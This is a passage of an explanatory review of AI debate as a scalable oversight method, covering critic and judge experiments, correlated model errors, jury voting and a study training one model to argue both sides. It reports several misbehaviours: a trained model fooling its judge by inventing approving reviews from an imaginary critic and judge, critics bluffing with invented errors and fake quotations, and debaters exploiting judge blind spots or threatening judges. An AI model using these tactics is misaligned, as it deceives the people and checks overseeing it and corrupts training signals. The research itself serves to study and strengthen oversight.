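Elasky and colleagues also had judges decide after reading only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The table gives macro-F1 for each format and includes competition mathematics, which they added in June 2026.

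| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
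| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On mathematics, how much debate helps depends on the baseline. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by more than six points but does no better than showing the judge only the solution. Debate leads consultancy here because the consultant's speeches make the judge less accurate than it is with the solution alone. The smallest Qwen judge does best when it hears no speeches after the critic's opening, or no critic at all. On the logic puzzles, and for the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate beats both baselines by a wide margin.

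Replying to the other side does have value, since the critic's opening is already a reply to the solution it has read. The proposer's answer to the critic and everything after it add nothing. When Elasky and colleagues instead gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution without reading the other's work, the larger Qwen pairing showed no significant gain over one consultant, and the smaller one lost 5.6 points. When the judge couldn't see the text, a second advocate closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate because it brought evidence the judge lacked. Here the judge already has the evidence and needs someone to find the mistake.

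This is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on long exchanges like the twenty or so halvings in the prime-counting example. In the experiments, a capable critic that could find the error could usually point to it at once. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. But neither group trained its debaters to use extra turns well, and speeches that don't change the verdict might still be useful in training.

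Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, found a more mixed effect in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. To imitate training, the group selected the solutions that the judge scored highest and measured how often they were correct. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on programming problems and on puzzles from an older ARC set, but lowered it on formal proofs.

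Without a critic, selecting programming solutions more strongly for the judge's approval made them less accurate, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no measurable difference. So a mild mismatch between the debaters, in which the proposer could pick its best attempt from many and the critic had only one, did no visible harm. But with only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

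### Is it still a debate?

When Elasky and colleagues published their results online, one commenter objected that the method did not sound like adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic assesses whether the solution is right and reports its assessment, and no debater has to defend a falsehood. The commenter argued that scalable oversight research should test the adversarial case.

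Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is collaborative. They chose it because it allows a fair comparison with a consultant who also argues for its own solution. They also described how it could become a game for training. When the proposer and critic disagree, one would gain reward and the other would lose it. When they agree, both would lose reward if they were wrong and get nothing otherwise. They plan to train models under both these rules and zero-sum ones.

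The objection limits what the experiments can show about equal debaters. Debaters need equal ability so that each can expose the other's lies, but a critic who is free to agree can endorse a false solution, leaving the judge with no opposing argument. The experiments measure the value of a second opinion from an equally able critic. They don't address the harder question of whether the judge can still pick out the truth when that critic has a reason to argue against it.

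The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because balanced verdicts score higher even when they are random. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so it could score lower without being less informative.

This explained little of the difference. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79% of solutions after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. If judges had accepted solutions at random at these rates, their scores would have differed by about one point, but the actual difference was 14 points. Debate also raised plain accuracy, by 10.8 percentage points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. These gains are smaller than the headline figures but still substantial.

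The choice of problems is harder to assess. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges' false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark's tests. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but the test required one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge rightly accepted the result, but it failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. The explanation is plausible, but they still dropped a dataset on which debate had failed, and their positive results come from the datasets they kept.

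### When both copies miss the same mistake

In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates on mathematics, the problem was about handing out sweets to a class of 25 students. The proposer added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic, a copy of the same model, confirmed the reasoning and arithmetic. The official answer is different, but the critic never questioned how the proposer had read the problem.

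Two debaters who score equally on a test of ability may share few of their mistakes or all of them. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 problems. If their errors are independent, they will both fail on about nine. If they fail on exactly the same problems, they will both fail on 30, and the pair will be nearly useless for catching errors unless the models can recognise mistakes they would have made themselves.

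They sometimes can, as the higher scores for checking than for solving suggest. But models seem to be worse at checking their own work than other models' work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and verifiers, and measured how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

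Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more closely the verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong solutions. Training models to reason made them better at solving problems and at checking other families' solutions, but more likely to approve their own errors. One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that these models already check themselves while they work, which leaves few errors that a second check by the same model could catch. Qwen3 models checked themselves in 96% of their solutions.

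These verifiers only accepted or rejected a solution and never argued about it, but the critic does something close to this in its opening statement. As these results would predict, Elasky and colleagues' critics made most of their mistakes by approving wrong solutions rather than by objecting to correct ones.

A critic from another company would not be fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did any two highly accurate models.

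Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so they compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from two equally accurate models whose errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

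A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

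If the trend continues, better debaters will have a larger share of their remaining errors in common, and in that respect they will be less able to correct each other. Both sides would agree on the wrong answer, or the critic would attack the wrong step, so the error would not show up as a lost debate. The evidence is indirect, because these studies compare the answers models give, not the flaws they can find in someone else's reasoning.

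The obvious remedy is to have models from different families debate each other, but two different models are rarely equal in ability, and the judge may favor one of them. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested.

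In all of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debaters and the judge came from the same model family. A second commenter pointed out that a judge might follow a related model's arguments more easily, but might also share its blind spots. Elasky and colleagues replied that they expected the blind spots to matter more and would run debates across families to find out.

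## People and weaker models as judges of an equal debate

Carro and colleagues tested different judges with the same debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that argued over little-known scientific and technical topics. The judges were 507 people and eight language models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks.

The questions concern ten developments, including mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. For each development, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that works reliably. One narrower question is what the United States did about commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true answer is that it banned such flights, which held back an existing market, and the false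 answer is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The one with the false answer also had to argue from the false general statement throughout, so it couldn't end up restating the true account in other words. In this debate, one copy cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. Neither had a source text to quote, so the judge had to decide which copy to believe about the facts.

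### What the judges believed beforehand

People first chose between the two general statements. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Each person then answered the narrower question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and answered again.

Starting accuracy was low by design. The topics were obscure, the false answers matched the true ones in length and detail, and about half the judges held a general belief that favored the wrong answer. Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, 41.3% were correct at the start, including 61.7% of grounded judges and 20.0% of erroneous judges.

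The models already knew many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% right before reading anything. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general belief into each model's standing instructions and ran every debate once with each, which lowered most models' accuracy to about half. With three small open models, they also tried assigning personas and altering internal activations, but the latter alone instilled the belief less well than written instructions did.

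An induced belief may not behave like a real one. The model had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false answer after a good rebuttal may just be following the first instruction.

### Debate helped people

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). With a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the procedure had no effect. Carro and colleagues raised their p-values to account for the number of tests they ran.

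The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which could explain some of its gain, because people who begin below half will move towards half if they guess the second time. But guessing would change right and wrong answers at similar rates, and after the debates 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. In the consultancies, 16 of 39 wrong answers and 18 of 41 right ones changed. Debate moved people selectively towards the right answer, although the final accuracies of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy are too close for groups of this size to establish a difference by themselves.

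Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. After a debate, confident answers were more likely to be correct. Among people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 61.3% of final answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of the 28% given with a confidence of at least 85. A developer could therefore discard the verdicts of unsure judges, but would then need more judges.

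An accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two answers, and the erroneous judges reached only 44.4%. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who had verified quotations, did far better. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changed people's minds about the wider topic by asking them a different narrower question afterwards. Accuracy was 58.4%, against 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, but the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0).

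*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had already made a similar comparison on contested claims about COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy by 10% overall. The improvement was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. In Carro and colleagues' study, people with mistaken beliefs gained 24.4 points and the others gained 8.5, though neither change is significant on its own. One likely reason for the larger gain is that people care less about the history of supersonic aviation than about a pandemic they lived through, so they give up a wrong belief about it more easily. Judges with mistaken beliefs also had more room to improve.

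### Models gained less, and some lost

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after reading the debates, first with its own beliefs and then averaged over the true and false beliefs that the researchers induced through its instructions.

| Judge | Own beliefs | p | Induced beliefs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | .044 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | .16 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
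| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 1.0 | 50.3% → 60.1% | < .001 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 1.0 | 53.8% → 60.9% | .022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | .068 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | .17 | 53.1% → 51.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | .48 | 63.1% → 43.8% | < .01 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | < .01 | 44.2% → 39.8% | .66 |

With their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. The losses for Claude, Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. Claude also lost accuracy after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

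Some of the averages are flat because large movements in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.2 rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief induced but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one, so the same debates strengthened whichever view it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from both starting points, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief.

The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With its own beliefs, Gemma chose correctly 67.7% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. The debaters were copies of one model and wrote simultaneously, so the advantage comes purely from being placed first, and it is larger than most of the differences in skill that experimenters have measured. Showing every debate in both orders treats the two sides fairly but can't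 make the verdicts accurate, because a judge that always picks the first argument will be right exactly half the time.

To explain why people gained from debate when most models did not, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters and Gemma too far below them. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and it fits people badly, since they were presumably the furthest behind on these topics.

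A simpler explanation is that the debates gave people information they lacked, while the larger models already had most of it. This fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that a critic must be better than the judge at recognising correct answers. It doesn't explain why Gemma, which initially answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly, got many of those wrong after reading a competent case for the other side.

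In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, model judges with personas imitating people's beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without personas. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, however, debate did not significantly improve the judgments of any of the small open models, with or without a persona.

### Juries

A single judge's mistakes might matter less if several judges voted. Carro and colleagues tested this after the fact by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = .028), but after the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than majority voting.

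The arithmetic of voting shows what a jury can contribute. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

Voting raises accuracy to 61% for judges who are right 57.6% of the time, but lowers it to 37% for judges who are right 41.3% of the time. It helps only when individual judges are right more than half the time, so the debate must first bring them above that level.

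Discussion among the judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, which is not a significant change after correction (p = .118), and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their confidence kept rising, from 66 to 71. Among people who instead discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is also not significant.

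Discussion among model judges could reduce their accuracy. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges, inducing a bare majority to hold one belief and the rest to hold the opposite. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1% (p < .001 for both comparisons). Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), mostly in panels where the majority held the true belief.

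Minority judges also changed their minds more often when they held the true belief. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned it, compared with 17.7% of those with the false belief. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges with the true belief had been more confident than those with the false one. Carro and colleagues say this could challenge Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

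This result offers only limited support for that conclusion. In the three-judge panels, the difference is not significant after accounting for the judges' confidence (p = .22). The researchers also concede that the models may have committed more firmly to the false beliefs than to the true ones.

The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where the judges came from five different models, each with its own demographic persona. In panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of those with the false belief. In panels of three, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. The reversal is significant with seven judges (p < .001) but not with three (p = .21).

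Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while panels of seven identical judges went from 50.9% to 48.1% (p = .13). The models and the personas varied together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Adding more judges made no reliable difference to final accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, suggests why. Its top judges shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct few of them. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. Having the judges debate one another did worse than using the strongest judge alone.

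### A liar who knows where the judge goes wrong

Mistakes that judges share are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary vote, because a debater can look for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues report the paper's argument that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

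The prime-counting debate shows why an equally capable opponent doesn't protect against a judge's mistake. Suppose the judge is right about every number up to a million except 91, which she thinks is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice claims one prime too many. Each time the range is halved, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob can count perfectly, so he correctly challenges that half every time. The debate ends with the two disagreeing about whether 91 is prime, and the judge sides with Alice.

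A judge who made random errors on 1% of numbers would let Alice win about one time in a hundred. But a judge whose only error is believing that 91 is prime lets her win whenever she likes, however clever Bob is. A jury helps only if most of its members don't share that error.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will fare against a debater who can choose where to lie. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe the average case and not the worst one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* raised this problem in 2019, comparing such errors to a software bug that a debater learns to exploit. It adds that a debater could bribe or threaten the judge, and wouldn't need the power to carry out the threat as long as the judge believed it.

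Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested milder forms of manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both worked from the same facts. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias, using early framing, logical fallacies, professional jargon or sheer length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right (p = .002). None of the techniques had a significant effect alone.

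The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the figure may be too high for ordinary rhetoric. Moving an even contest to 58.6% takes about 60 rating points in the Elo formula, enough to cancel a modest advantage from arguing for the truth. If both debaters used the same tricks equally well, the effects might cancel out, which would be another reason to use equally capable debaters. Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, so they did not test this.

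Human debaters find such openings without being trained to. Of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, 29% involved a dishonest debater appealing to a false intuition the judge held, and 38% involved the judge missing a clear argument from the honest side.

### Letting the two models settle it

If the judge is the weak point, another approach is to leave the judge less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on. Each then revises its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns, and then a weaker model reads the exchange and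 gives the final answer. In the debate used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

They tested both methods on 620 expert-level questions where the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two judges and three sets of questions. In double consultancy, neither model saw the other's case.

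| Models | Judge alone | Better model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |

Across both pairs, disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but the advantage depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. They argue that a stronger judge can learn from watching two sides attack each other, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreed answer.

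The weak judges checked very little, though. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases for each pair, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the scores mostly measure how often discussion led the two models to the right answer. For GPT-4o and Claude, a developer would have done better to take Claude's first answer every time than to use the discussion.

That comparison also shows that the models in each pair were not equally accurate on these questions. One was right about 35% of the time and the other about 65%. Part of the gain over debate may come from the weaker model deferring to the stronger one, which could not happen between equally capable models.

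Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods. When both models settle on the same false answer, the judge hears no objection. The same problem arises with Elasky and colleagues' critic, which was free to agree.

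## Training one model to argue both sides

The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues were not rewarded for winning. In training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so each debater learns whatever persuades the judge from its own position. When one model plays both debaters, both sides have the same knowledge and skill, but one position can still have an advantage. A proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while the critic reads the solution before choosing an objection.

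Kenton and colleagues published a detailed study of this kind of training in August 2026. The training improved the model only after they stopped the critic from winning almost every debate.

### How the training works

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

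For each problem, the software picks one turn of the debate at random. It runs the debate once up to that turn, has the model write several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Training then shifts the model towards the versions that earned higher rewards. About half of the data trains the solutions and half trains the critiques, and both update the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour). The model reasons before each turn, and neither the judge nor the other side sees that reasoning.

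The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If a different critique of the same solution cuts the proposer's votes from six to four, the proposer's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the critic's rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The critic gains the same amount whether the new critique exposed a real mistake or just sounded more alarming. The rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which Kenton and colleagues used only to measure the results.

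### What the critic added

They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The baseline has no critic, and the judge sees only the solution. In the other, a program checks each final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on how well any method that relies on a judge can perform.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, with the weak judge | 72.6% |
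| Proposer and critic, with the weak judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, with the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small and rests on four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, three baseline runs and a single run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

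Comparing peak accuracy favors the baseline, though. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak, while accuracy under debate held steady. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably train past that point.

The baseline declined because the model learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

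MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct ones that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63 and the average reward is 0.75. If the model then learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.93 but the coefficient falls to 0.25. In the baseline, the reward rose and the coefficient fell in the same way, while under debate the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

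Late in the baseline training, the judge accepted a wrong solution to which the model had added favourable reviews from an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come next. The correct number is 704, since the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the other letters before it arrives. Similar impersonation of reviewers appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

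With a critic in the debate, the proposer did not develop these habits. In one debate, it had to minimise an expression and used the smallest value that one necessary condition allowed for a variable. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that this value was unattainable, because the underlying equation would then have only one real root and the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic invented an objection to how the proposer had handled a special case. The judge checked the objection and dismissed it.

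An even contest between copies of a model does not produce this benefit by itself. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one it preferred. Both sides had the same task, so neither had a role advantage, but neither criticised the other. The model learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline.

### Testing whether the two roles keep pace

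The proposer and the critic train against each other, so the proposer's win rate is a poor measure of what either has learned. It can stay at 60% whether both are improving or neither is. Cross-play, which matches a proposer from one stage of training with a critic from another, can distinguish the two cases. The table below gives hypothetical win rates for the proposer.

| | Early proposer | Late proposer |
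|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 60% | 75% |
| Late critic | 45% | 60% |

Both the proposer and the critic have improved, since the later version of each does better against an unchanged opponent. A developer who looked only at debates between versions of the same age would miss this, because the result would be 60% both times.

Kenton and colleagues built a larger table of this kind from a run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched each version with opponents from the same, slightly earlier and slightly later stages of training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy on the held-out problems also levelled off. The critic improved only until about 25%. After those points, neither showed a consistent trend, and there was no sign that they were cycling through strategies, with each beating the last until an old one worked again.

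The test measures whether the roles improve together, not whether they are evenly matched. The win rates would be just as stable if the critic won 95% of debates at every stage. The judge also decides who wins, so a later version may have become better at mathematics or only more persuasive.

To find out why the critic stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on solutions from a fixed proposer, using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could learn to recognise mistakes but struggled to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first verdict. A more capable critic would not solve either problem.

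### How the critic won by writing more

In the first runs, which had no word limits, the critic won on almost every problem with long critiques. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that solution accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to its seeing the solution first and adapting its attack.

The Elo formula from earlier can show why such an imbalance damages training. Let R be the proposer's role advantage in rating points, which is negative when the rules favour the critic. With two copies of one model, the skill gap D is zero, and the proposer's chance of winning is

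P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R ± T)/400))

The sign before T is plus when the solution is correct and minus when it is wrong. The hypothetical chances below assume a truth advantage of 100 points.

| R | Correct solution wins | Wrong solution wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| −500 | 9% | 3% | 6 points |

The truth advantage is the same in both rows, but the proposer gains far less from being right in the second row. With only eight votes per debate, chance can easily hide a difference that small. If the critic wins every vote on every solution, the votes provide no training signal.

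Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. A critic that exceeded its limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, but it could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy and the general course of training were similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated again, but the proposer's accuracy did not drop.

The word limits have a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge. The rules made this worse because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic exposes such a step, the judge may have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is wrong.

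The limits did not make the critic honest either. Its critiques often identified steps that the solution had really skipped, but they also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They used bold type and capitals, and claimed that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the developer restricts the players.

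### Why instructions did not hold

The critic's standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker," told it to put the truth first, and asked it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics were also free to agree, and the judges relied heavily on their opinions. The result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that such a critic will stop agreeing if training rewards it only for rejections.

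Training also made the debaters stop following instructions to deceive, though not equally in both roles. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a mistake that would lead to a wrong answer, it obeyed at first, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. It later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake, with both the standard judge and a weakened one.

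A critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training. Its reward gave it little reason to stop, because a convincing invented error wins votes against a correct solution. The proposer's accuracy still rose to about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues note that instructing a model to deceive is a mild test, since training might not undo deception a model had learned on its own.

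That result supports their view that the critic's honesty matters less than it seems. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A biased critic makes training stricter, because the proposer has to write solutions that survive unfair attacks as well as fair ones.

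This view has two difficulties. First, an unfair critic helps only while correct solutions still do better than wrong ones, and the collapse in the early runs shows that this condition can fail. Second, the lawyer and the witness are the same model here, so the developer deploys the same weights that learned to bluff as a critic. Kenton and colleagues have yet to test how debate training affects a model's tendency to deceive in other situations.

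### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see how much debate depends on it. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared training without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

The judge's verdicts got worse fastest without a critic and slowest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the model trained by the weakened judge came close to the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with only a critic. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge because its verdicts were already stable.

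The transcripts suggest why the weak judge needed the rebuttal. Without one, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge usually believed it. When the proposer could reply, it could expose these false claims, and the judge then paid more attention to the mathematics. But the proposer also used bold type and capitals in its replies, and accused the critic of misconduct.

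A rebuttal gives the judge more information, but it also moves the last word from the critic to the proposer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a fairer balance between the roles. Letting the critic reply once more would help separate these effects, and another group had trained debaters in that format.

### When the critic has the last word

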